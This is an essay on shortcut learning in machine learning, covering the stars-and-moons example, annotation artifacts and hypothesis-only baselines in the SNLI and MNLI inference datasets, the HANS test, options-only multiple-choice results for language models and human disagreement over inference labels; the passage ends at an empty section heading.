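# Shortcut Learning: Model Failure or Flaw in the Task Definition?

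## What a shortcut is and where the fault could lie

Shortcut learning is a common failure in machine learning. A model scores well on a benchmark (a fixed test that researchers use to compare systems) by using a rule its designers never intended, and the rule breaks when conditions change. In the stock example, most photographs of cows also contain pasture, so a model can label nearly all of them correctly by detecting pasture. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran a few cow pictures through a commercial image-labelling service. The service labelled cows in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For one picture from the seaside, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal.

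In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many such cases under one heading, from object recognition to hiring software. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on data like the training data but fails where the intended rule would succeed. Few people dispute that such rules are common across the field, but they disagree about what has gone wrong when a model learns one. The fault could lie in the model and the way it learns, in the examples and their labels, or in a task defined too loosely to exclude the rule.

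### Training and testing

Most of the systems in this dispute learn by supervised training. The developer supplies examples, each pairing an input, such as a photograph or two sentences, with a label. The model is a function with many adjustable numbers, which start at random values. During training, the model predicts a label for an input, a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the supplied label, and an optimiser adjusts the numbers so that the next prediction is slightly better.

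The usual principle behind this is empirical risk minimization. Given $n$ examples, training looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average loss on them:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The developer wants a low expected loss on future examples, but nobody can compute that without knowing the distribution that will produce them. The average loss on the training examples is used instead, which is reasonable when there are plenty of examples and the future ones come from the same source. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik (1991) put stating the problem in mathematical terms first among the steps towards solving an applied problem. In this case, the mathematical statement includes inputs, labels and a penalty for wrong answers, but no term for how the model should arrive at the right ones.

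A model could get a low training loss by memorising, so researchers hold back some of the examples at random and test on those. This is a same-distribution test (or i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"), because the training and test examples both come from the training distribution and share its regularities. Sometimes researchers have to work to make the two sets match. The original NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled it so that both sets had a similar mix of writers. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) remark of this case in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us".

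A shifted test (out-of-distribution, or o.o.d.) uses examples that differ systematically from the training data. The same approach can score very differently on the two kinds of test. Beery and colleagues, in their main experiment, trained a classifier on animal pictures from motion-triggered cameras at ten places in the American Southwest. The classifier got 19.06% wrong on pictures taken at those ten places on other days, and 41.04% wrong at nine new places in the same region with largely the same animals. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal cut both error rates by more than half, to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the ratio between them rose from about 2.2 to 2.4. So cropping out most of the scenery did not eliminate whatever the classifier had picked up from the familiar places.

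For language, much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise sentence supports, contradicts or leaves open a hypothesis sentence. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built a collection of 570,152 such pairs. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for one new sentence per label. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" their instructions gave these examples:

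- Entailment (the hypothesis is definitely true): "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral (it might be true): "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction (it is definitely false): "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The workers wrote the hypotheses on request, and their habits left annotation artifacts, which are patterns of wording that help predict the label without the premise.

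### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by how much they get right, and illustrate this with a toy problem in which a small neural network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right.

The widest group in their taxonomy contains every possible rule, including hopeless ones such as "call it a star if there is a white pixel", which fails because moons have white pixels too. A smaller group contains the rules that fit the training pictures. Some of these overfit, meaning they give the wrong answer on new pictures from the same source. A still smaller group also passes a same-distribution test, and it contains both the shortcuts and the intended solution. Only the intended solution also works as people expect on shifted tests.

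In the toy problem at least three rules get as far as passing the same-distribution test. A model can go by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. Here is how these three and two worse rules fare:

| Rule | Training pictures | Same-distribution test | Shifted test: new positions | Shifted test: random sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any white pixel means "star" | fails | fails | fails | fails |
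| Memorise each training picture | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Location | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Number of white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The network learned location. When the researchers moved the stars and moons around, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing.

Geirhos and colleagues write that the difference between the intended rule and the shortcut is "not something a neural network can possibly infer from the training data". They say that which rule counts as intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", although people firmly expect it to be shape in this case. Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis go further in *Shortcuts*, a magazine version of the paper published in The Gradient the same year. They argue that location and shape are both valid solutions under the training set-up, so there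 is no reason to expect the network to prefer either.

That last step seems a bit quick, because the network's design might give a reason to prefer one rule even if the pictures don't. The network in the toy problem was fully connected, with a separate connection from each unit to every pixel. According to a footnote in the original paper, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have used the location shortcut. So the training data allowed more than one rule, and something about the learner determined which one it learned. Underspecification is the general name for this situation, in which many different rules pass the same training and testing procedure equally well.

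In the table, the pixel-counting rule passes the test with new positions, because a shifted test exposes only the shortcuts it happens to break. Whoever designs the test has to think of breaking them, and has to know already what the right answer is supposed to depend on. Geirhos and colleagues list a well-defined intended solution among the conditions for a good shifted test. If the designers had wanted the pictures sorted by position, the same network would have been correct and shape would have been the shortcut. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, make a similar point about pictures of landbirds and waterbirds. Water in the background is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label but that the model should not rely on, if the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics. If the task is to classify by habitat,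 the model should rely on the water, and the bird's appearance is spurious.

### The learner, the data or the task

The developer could fix the toy problem in at least three ways: switch to a convolutional network, scatter the stars and moons over all positions in the training pictures, or specify in the task that shape is what counts and find a way to convey it to the learner. Any of these should remove the location rule, so the toy problem cannot show whether the learner, the data or the task definition was at fault. Larger cases offer more support for each view.

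Those who blame the learner usually have empirical risk minimization in their sights. Arjovsky and colleagues write that minimising training error leads machines into "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data". They give a small example with a quantity $Y$ to predict, a cause of it, $X_1$, and an effect of it, $X_2$:

$$X_1 = \text{noise}(\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \text{noise}(\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise}(1)$$

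The brackets give the variance of each noise term. A least-squares fit that uses both inputs puts a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on the cause and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on the effect. With $\sigma^2 = 10$ that is about 0.09 and 0.91, and with $\sigma^2 = 20$ about 0.05 and 0.95. The fit relies almost entirely on the effect because the effect tracks $Y$ more closely. If someone sets $X_2$ to a million, the prediction will be wildly off. A fit that used only $X_1$ would have a weight of exactly 1 in all these cases, and changing $X_2$ would not affect its prediction.

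If this diagnosis is right, the remedy is a different training principle. Arjovsky and colleagues propose to separate the training data by "environment" (place, time, measuring conditions) and to look for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is best in every environment. In the example, that representation is $X_1$. Other such remedies leave the data unchanged and give more weight in training to the hard examples, which a shortcut tends to get wrong. Arjovsky and colleagues still place some of the fault in the data, however. They write that machines "justifiably inherit" the biases of their data, and their method needs a record of which environment each example came from. They concede that most datasets do not come in a form that helps.

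Blaming the data for a shortcut requires a standard that the data fail to meet. Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, provides one by distinguishing two ways of specifying a language task, an informal description and a dataset of examples. Suppose the task is to judge whether a sentence is true of a picture, and in the dataset all the sentences that mention giraffes are true and all the others are false. A model could then do well without seeing the pictures. Schlangen takes this as evidence that the dataset is deficient relative to the description, which may itself be fine.

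Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, describes a real case close to the giraffe example. In a popular collection of real and fake news, the real articles all come from one newswire and the fake ones from other outlets. A classifier given only each article's subject tag got a perfect score, because the two classes share no tags. Verma then removed the tags and other giveaways and tested on topics that were absent from training. A simple linear model lost 5.2 points of average precision (a measure of how well it ranks fake articles above real ones), and a more powerful language model lost 12.9. Verma concludes that the limitation is "a property of the data rather than of model expressiveness". The comparison is strong evidence against the idea that the models were just too weak. But both models were trained in the ordinary way, so a critic of empirical risk minimization could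 accept these results and still blame the training method.

NLI also has a recent example. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted all the nouns from the sentences. Models that answer directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on one familiar benchmark, but only 14–29% on another designed to fool models. They think this contrast "tells us more about the benchmark than about the model", although the one model they tested that reasons before answering did not fit the pattern.

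If the data is at fault, the remedy is better data. In *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) list the usual measures: telling crowd workers to avoid giveaway words, filtering out examples that are too easy, splitting the data so that the test set has different biases, and adding altered copies of examples. They note that these measures address only the biases that somebody has recognised. According to Geirhos and colleagues, adding more data of the same kind rarely helps. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that come from sampling, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures, from those that exist in the world. Waterbirds are on water more often than landbirds, so even a perfectly representative dataset would contain that correlation.

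The remaining possibility is the task definition, which Du and colleagues do not include among their three key origins of shortcuts (the training data, the model and the fine-tuning procedure). Steinmann and colleagues give it as their first reason why models learn shortcuts, saying that a model's task is generally not precisely defined. A model that has to separate waterbirds from landbirds receives pictures and labels, but nothing that tells it what makes a bird a waterbird. Broad task statements like this specify the output but not how to reach it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe developers as having a loose idea of some true function, a training set that infinitely many functions fit perfectly, and limited control over which of those functions training finds. Which correlations the model should have used then depends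 on what the developer intended, and researchers apply several different standards when they call a correlation spurious.

Sometimes a short task statement does not even determine the correct output. Bowman and colleagues discuss a premise that says a boat sank in the Pacific and a hypothesis that says it sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same event and neutral if they don't, and the definition of NLI doesn't specify which to assume. They resolved this by tying both sentences to a single scene, in effect adding a condition to the task.

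*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compared language models that differed only in the random seed used in training, and concluded that shortcut learning can be a symptom of ambiguity in how people specify a model. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) draws the practical consequence that designing learning methods requires additional task-specific information.

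It is doubtful how fully a task can be specified. Geirhos and colleagues think that the intended solution to a complex problem is "mostly impossible to formalise", and that this is why people turn to machine learning. If the designers of a bird classifier could fully define a waterbird, they would have little need for training pictures. Steinmann and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to define more specific tasks and get data to match. Even without a full definition, a designer can still say which features to ignore or under which conditions the rule has to hold. Another option is to drop the task. Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis raise this in The Gradient for systems that would assess credit scores from skin colour or ethnicity, or gender from superficial appearance, where a shortcut can make a questionable task look perfectly solvable.

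## How annotators' habits become predictive cues

A shortcut can enter a dataset while people are writing its examples. The best-documented case is Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI), a collection of sentence pairs that Bowman and colleagues built, along with its successor, MNLI. Researchers have traced some of the cues in SNLI to the workers' instructions.

### Writing to order

About 2,500 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote the SNLI hypotheses. Each worker's screen had three empty text fields, one for each label. A help page warned against reusing the same sentence for many captions, which a few workers had done. The workers' sentences were typically around seven words long, about as short as they could be while still allowing a clear judgment.

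Each new pair took its label from the field in which the worker had typed the sentence. For about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set, four other workers then labelled each pair, and the majority of the five votes decided its final label. This check can catch a mislabelled pair but not a pattern that runs through thousands of correctly labelled ones.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used almost the same procedure for MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs. They thought SNLI had become too easy and that photo captions left out too much of English, such as talk about beliefs or the past. They therefore took their premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction, and kept five of the ten out of the training set. The premises were more varied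 than SNLI's, but the 387 workers still wrote one sentence per label.

### Guessing the label without the premise

If the workers' wording reveals the label, a classifier should often guess the label correctly from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested this with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only the words and pairs of adjacent words in a text. It scored 67.0% on the SNLI test set, where always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. On MNLI, it scored 53.9% in the genres it had trained on and 52.3% in new ones, compared with about 35% in both cases for always choosing the most common label.

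The difference between familiar and new genres was small. Williams and colleagues had designed the new genres as a shifted test, but only the premises shifted. Annotators doing the same task still wrote the hypotheses, so the test could not expose cues that came from that task.

Most of the telltale words look like traces of quick recipes for producing a sentence:

- For entailment, workers made the premise vaguer. A dog became an "animal", a guitar an "instrument" and a beach "outdoors", and exact numbers became "some" or "at least".
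- For neutral, they added a plausible detail ("tall", "sad", "favorite") or a reason, which brought in words like "because".
- For contradiction, they used "nobody", "no" and "never", or said that someone was "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

Hypothesis length also helped predict the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses had seven or fewer. The premise contained every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailed pairs, compared with 0.2% of other pairs.

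Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the example in the SNLI instructions primed the workers. For a premise about two dogs in a field, it gave "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence and a neutral sentence in which the dogs had a purpose, "to catch a stick". Priming is a plausible explanation for the cues "animal" and "outdoors", although the researchers did not test it by collecting data with a different example. It doesn't explain why negation became a strong cue, because the example contradiction, in which the pets were sitting on a couch, contained no negation. Negation was also a strong cue in MNLI, whose instructions used other examples. Workers probably used it because it is the easiest way to write something false.

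The classifier must be combining many weak cues, because even the five words most typical of contradiction in SNLI each appear in at most 3.2% of the contradictions. Banning a handful of words would not have prevented this.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using a neural network that had been competitive on the full task. On six of them, the network did better than always guessing the most common label. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI. All 52 occurrences of "Nobody" they counted in SNLI hypotheses were in contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping".

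Their comparison somewhat supports the idea that writing on request is the problem. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the only two datasets whose hypotheses people wrote to fit a label. On three of the five datasets where people only judged ready-made pairs, the network did no better than always guessing the most common label. But computer-generated hypotheses can also contain cues. In one dataset, a program had made hypotheses by swapping in supposed paraphrases, and many of those that were not entailed were ungrammatical ("That is the way the system creations"). Poliak and colleagues checked samples of 50 hypotheses that the network had classified correctly. In the "entailed" sample, 88% were grammatical, compared with only 20% in the "not entailed" sample.

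Another of the ten datasets tests, for instance, whether a participant in an event was sentient. The network did well without the premise because it could use general knowledge, such as that experts are sentient and campaigns aren't. Poliak and colleagues say that using such knowledge is "not strictly wrong", though it means the premise was not needed. A high score without the premise therefore shows that the hypothesis is informative, but not whether the information is an annotation artifact or a fact about the world.

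### Whether full models use the cues

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether models that see both sentences still rely on the telltale words. They divided the test sets into Easy pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and Hard pairs, which it had not. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on SNLI's Easy pairs and 72.7% on the Hard ones. On MNLI genres that also appear in the training data, the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%.

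They conclude that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". The gap supports that conclusion, but it could also have other causes. A model that really compared the sentences would also do well on Easy pairs, and Hard pairs may be harder for reasons unrelated to wording. Also, a model would probably need to use the premise quite a lot to score 72.7% on pairs where the wording misled another classifier.

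*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It tested RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, with premises that contained no useful information. Relying on the wording of the hypotheses, the model was still 23.3 points more accurate on those from Easy pairs than on those from Hard pairs, where it did worse than random guessing.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had one language model remove a suspicious feature, such as a negation word, from a sentence pair while keeping the relation between the sentences. A second model checked the edit. They then looked at whether the edit changed the classifier's prediction. Nine of the ten features they tested had an effect on BERT, another widely used language model. Only six affected RoBERTa, which was unaffected by contradiction cues that BERT used, although both had trained on MNLI. So the cues a model picked up depended on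 the model as well as the data.

### The task or the annotator

Individual annotators can also have their own habits. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, asked whether models were learning these individual styles. They trained BERT separately on MNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and CommonsenseQA.

Adding the writer's identity to each example raised BERT's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The 1.7-point gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. BERT was also often able to identify prolific writers from the text alone on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, including one who had written 24% of OpenBookQA, but it did poorly on MNLI.

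The more important test used examples by writers absent from the training set. For OpenBookQA, Geva and colleagues held out five small groups of writers, and accuracy was between 12 and 23 points lower than on random splits of the same size. Each group had written only about 45 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are noisy, but accuracy was lower for all five. On CommonsenseQA and MNLI, accuracy dropped in about half the cases.

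To check whether the held-out annotators had just written harder examples, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific annotator at a time, then moved 10–30% of that person's examples into the training set. If the examples were inherently hard, this should barely improve accuracy. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on both question sets but barely changed on MNLI. They conclude that annotator bias is evident in the two question sets, and that the MNLI differences mostly reflect difficulty.

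Even so, fastText had classified more than half of MNLI's test pairs correctly without the premises. MNLI's cues are probably habits that most of its writers share. Geva and colleagues recommend using different people to write the training and test sets, which should expose one person's pet phrases but would do little about "nobody", because the new writers would use it too.

### Testing for a particular shortcut

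Some shortcuts use both sentences, so a test without the premise misses them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI were answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reused the words of the premise. They defined three versions of this rule, each a special case of the one before:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
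- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete phrase or clause in it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

They then generated 30,000 pairs from templates, called HANS, in which each rule gives the right answer half of the time. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing gets 50%. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set and did as follows on HANS:

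| Rule | MNLI training pairs for / against the rule | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 / 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 / 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 1,004 / 58 | 98% | 16% |

The rarity of counterexamples helps explain this. MNLI has 392,702 training pairs, so a model that got all 261 counterexamples wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point in training accuracy. A model could also handle 133 of the 261 with a separate rule about negation, because in those pairs the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care").

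HANS is somewhat artificial, and people find it harder than MNLI. Mechanical Turk workers scored 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded about half of them for failing simple control questions. Three people trained in linguistics averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was entailment (75%) or non-entailment (77%), while almost all of BERT's errors were on examples with one of those two answers. This is good evidence that BERT was using something like the suspected rules, although HANS scores can vary between training runs of the same model.

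McCoy and colleagues next added 30,000 new HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training set, enlarging it by about 8%. BERT's score rose to roughly 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI score rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT was therefore able to represent the distinctions, but ordinary training on MNLI had not led it to do so.

It is less clear how general the new rule was. With some templates left out of the extra training pairs, BERT got 98% on one of the missing types and 0% on another, passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis. The training pairs still included many passives that don't, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "non-entailment". On a separate set of sentences comparing two things, the extra training raised accuracy on the misleading cases from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

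### Did the model do anything wrong?

None of these four papers mainly blames the learner. Gururangan and colleagues point to how the task was framed and to the strategies workers used to finish it quickly. Poliak and colleagues add that the procedure neither guides workers towards less obvious examples nor rewards them for writing any. Geva and colleagues attribute the problem to a few people writing most of a dataset.

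McCoy and colleagues consider both the model's architecture and the training set as explanations, and lean towards the training set. Earlier work had found that BERT does well on grammatical tests that require telling subjects from objects, so it probably had the grammar it needed but did not learn from MNLI how that grammar bears on inference. In support of architecture, they cite SPINN, a model that receives each sentence already parsed. It scored 6% and 11% on two of the rules, while two other models trained on the same pairs scored at most 3%. All of these scores are low, so this is rather weak evidence for the importance of architecture.

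One can even argue that the model did nothing wrong. It was trained to achieve a low average loss on pairs in which those containing "nobody" were nearly always labeled contradiction. The test pairs came from the same procedure, and the cue held there too. As in the stars and moons example, nothing in the data showed which of the successful rules was intended.

The argument is stronger for SNLI, where most training labels record which kind of sentence the worker was asked to write. When other workers relabelled a sample, the majority label differed from the writer's on 6.8% of pairs, and another 2% had no majority label. A model that judged only meaning would mispredict the training label on many of these pairs. It could get some of them right by also using cues in how people write when asked for a contradiction, so reaching the lowest achievable training loss may require using the artifacts.

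This defence of the model seems correct if we judge it by its training objective. But nobody built these datasets to find out how crowd workers write. Bowman and colleagues presented inference as "a valuable testing ground for the development of semantic representations". Williams and colleagues wrote that success at NLI requires solving only one hard machine learning problem, representing what sentences mean. Poliak and colleagues quote the makers of MNLI, who wrote in a related paper that a successful system "needs to handle nearly the full complexity of natural language understanding". FastText handles almost none of that complexity, yet it got two thirds of SNLI right. If the model is not at fault, then the dataset's makers and users were wrong to claim that the test required this understanding.

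The paper that introduced MNLI already reports that 48% of the pairs containing a negation were contradictions, and that the first models tested "may be tracking it". It still recommends the dataset as a measure of sentence understanding, though the cue looked small at the time. Bowman, who had led SNLI and co-written MNLI, also co-authored the fastText study.

Artifacts don't necessarily make the datasets worthless. Gururangan and colleagues stress that they make no individual pair incorrect, since a dog really is an animal. The problem is the mix of pairs. Gururangan and colleagues also warn against simply deleting the Easy pairs. If you remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

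### Current language models

Today's large language models usually get an NLI question as a prompt with at most a few solved examples, so they have less opportunity to learn the habits of one dataset's annotators from hundreds of thousands of pairs. Their developers also rarely report NLI scores. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found only one major release paper that included them, the 2020 GPT-3 paper.

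They therefore tested six models, the largest being Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The best models reached 80–90% on some NLI benchmarks, including older ones like MNLI, once the prompt contained at least one example. They read 40 of the largest Llama's errors on MNLI and found every pair open to interpretation. These are 2024 models without chat training, so the scores are out of date, but the results suggest that MNLI had little left to measure by then except disputed labels. A high score on it also never showed that a model used the premise.

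Newer datasets try to keep the cues out from the start. For *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write pairs about Southeast Asian culture under rules that correspond to the findings from 2018 and 2019. The hypotheses for one premise could differ by at most four words in length, contradictions could not rest on a simple "not", and entailed hypotheses could not reuse too many words from the premise. Even so, a language model asked to write to a label evidently falls into habits much as people do. In a pilot, certain frequent words still went with certain labels, and the researchers had to ban those words too.

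They then discarded or regenerated every pair that either of two classifiers could label correctly. Only 2.07% of the candidates passed the first round. This filter may favour pairs in which the usual cues point to the wrong label, which is the kind of new artifact Gururangan and colleagues warned about. A pair can also pass the filter because its label is wrong. Native speakers reviewed the pairs and changed 8.89% of the labels.

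Showing a model the answer options of a multiple-choice question without the question itself is similar to withholding the premise. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 language models this way on three popular benchmarks, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. Letting the models reason before answering improved their options-only scores in 15 of 36 cases.

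*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) studied 27 models and found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to other performance only if the models reasoned before they saw the options.

Balepur and colleagues don't think answering correctly without seeing the question is always a flaw. They read the models' written reasoning and found some shallow tricks, such as picking the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to work out what the question had been. When a model guessed at the question for an ARC item, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if it got the item right and 9% if it got the item wrong. They treat the written reasoning as soft evidence because it may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

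Still, it can show which items need fixing. One question asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model no longer chose the correct answer.

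## When people disagree about the right answer

The idea of a shortcut depends on there being an intended answer, but for some NLI pairs, careful readers disagree about whether the hypothesis follows. Researchers were arguing about what should count as the right answer more than a decade before anyone found annotation artifacts in SNLI.

### A precise definition or a natural judgment

In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the premise is true. Makers of NLI datasets have rarely used this standard. The organisers of an early competition for NLI systems settled for an informal definition, under which a premise entails a hypothesis if a person reading the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. They admitted that it was "clearly not mature yet".

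*Natural Language Inference* (MacCartney, 2009) illustrates the gap between the two standards. The premise is that several airlines in a poll saw their costs grow more than expected, and the hypothesis is that some companies in the poll reported cost increases. An ordinary reader would accept the inference, but the hypothesis doesn't strictly follow, because an airline's costs can rise without the airline reporting it.

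*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) describes the dispute over the informal definition. In 2005, Annie Zaenen and colleagues asked for a more precise definition that would limit how much world knowledge a reader could bring in and distinguish what a sentence entails from what a speaker merely implies by it. Christopher Manning answered in 2006 that the task should feel natural to untrained people, and that systems should model the inferences people make in practice, including implied meanings. His ideal judges were "awake, careful, moderately intelligent and informed", but not academics who study meaning. In a talk that year, *Robust Textual Inference*, he described the task as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would" (Manning, 2006).

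Most later datasets followed Manning, who also helped make SNLI, in treating the right answer as whatever ordinary readers would infer. A pair on which readers split may then have no single right answer, whereas a precise definition allows for most readers to be mistaken. Dataset makers who take a majority vote assume that such splits are mostly noise.

### Noise or a second opinion

To test that assumption, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs from each of five NLI datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, and had 50 Mechanical Turk workers rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". The middle meant that the premise leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. The researchers dropped 14 workers whose ratings differed sharply from everyone else's and 37 who had given too few usable ratings, which did not affect their overall conclusions. That left 496 pairs with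 an average of 39 ratings each. The researchers rescaled each worker's ratings because people use sliders differently.

If there is one true answer plus noise, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve around that answer, perhaps a wide one if the pair is hard. If there are two camps, a mixture of bell curves should fit better:

$$p(r) = \sum_k w_k\, \mathcal{N}(r;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

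Here $r$ is a rating, and $w_k$ is the share of ratings that belong to curve $k$. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held back ten ratings and fitted both models to the rest. The mixture could use as many curves as seemed necessary to fit the ratings. They then compared how probable each model made the ten held-back ratings, because an extra curve that only captured noise should predict new ratings badly.

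The two models did equally well on most pairs, so one curve was enough. But 20% of pairs had a second curve with a weight above 0.2, and extra curves generally improved the fit to the held-back ratings. There were rarely more than two substantial groups. Some splits were over the meaning of a single word, such as whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

One might suspect that people disagree because they see isolated sentences and imagine different settings for them. So in a second experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski varied the context. They replaced one word in a Wikipedia sentence with a related word to make a hypothesis, then showed raters just the two words, the two sentences, or the whole paragraph followed by the hypothesis. Here is how disagreement changed:

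| What raters saw | Variance of ratings | Advantage of the mixture over one curve |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Paragraph | 0.56 | 0.22 |

More context was associated with more disagreement. In one example, raters agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, many decided that the paragraph ruled out picnicking, while a smaller group still thought picnicking was possible but not certain.

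The researchers call this study exploratory. Paragraphs take more effort to read than sentences, and tired or inattentive raters would produce a higher variance even if they all understood the text the same way. The researchers trust the right-hand column more, because random carelessness should widen a curve, not split it in two. But that column barely changes between sentences and paragraphs, and the difference is not statistically significant. Fatigue could therefore explain most of the increase in variance from 0.41 to 0.56. Still, the results are evidence against the hope that more context would resolve the disagreements.

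### What a hundred labels reveal

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected far more labels, 100 new ones per pair, using the usual three options instead of a slider. For the SNLI and MNLI parts of their dataset, ChaosNLI, they chose 3,113 pairs on which only three of the five original labels agreed, roughly 15% of each development set (data set aside for checking models). Workers first had to pass a test on five easy items, which about 40% failed, and the researchers kept adding easy items afterwards to catch carelessness.

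The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. Some of the disagreement disappeared with more votes. Three of the five original annotators had thought that a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. Other splits persisted. Half of the new annotators accepted that a person gliding under a huge parachute was "falling to safety", and half thought the description left this open.

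These splits are also reproducible. Nie and colleagues had a separate group of workers label each pair in a sample 100 times. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the distance between the two groups' distributions of answers was 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI.

Models did not reproduce these disagreements. A classifier such as BERT gives a probability for each label, so in principle it could put 0.6 on one answer and 0.4 on another where people split that way. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski compared BERT's probabilities with their raters' judgments, using only the 289 pairs where BERT's top answer matched both the original label and the new majority. The mismatch, measured by cross-entropy, was 0.37, compared with the 0.03 they would expect from chance variation alone. BERT's uncertainty mostly reflected its overall accuracy on a dataset. It nearly always put most of its probability on one label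 on SNLI and nearly always spread it across labels on a dataset of news sentences, whatever people thought of the individual pair. Nie and colleagues tested nine models from 2018–2020 and got similar results. On MNLI, none came closer to the human distribution than giving every label the same probability would.

The models' accuracy also fell as human agreement fell, from about 90% on the ChaosNLI pairs where people agreed most to about 50% where they agreed least. Nie and colleagues question whether trying to improve scores on the contested pairs is useful, since a model's answer there is little better than a guess at which label got the most votes.

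### Why readers split

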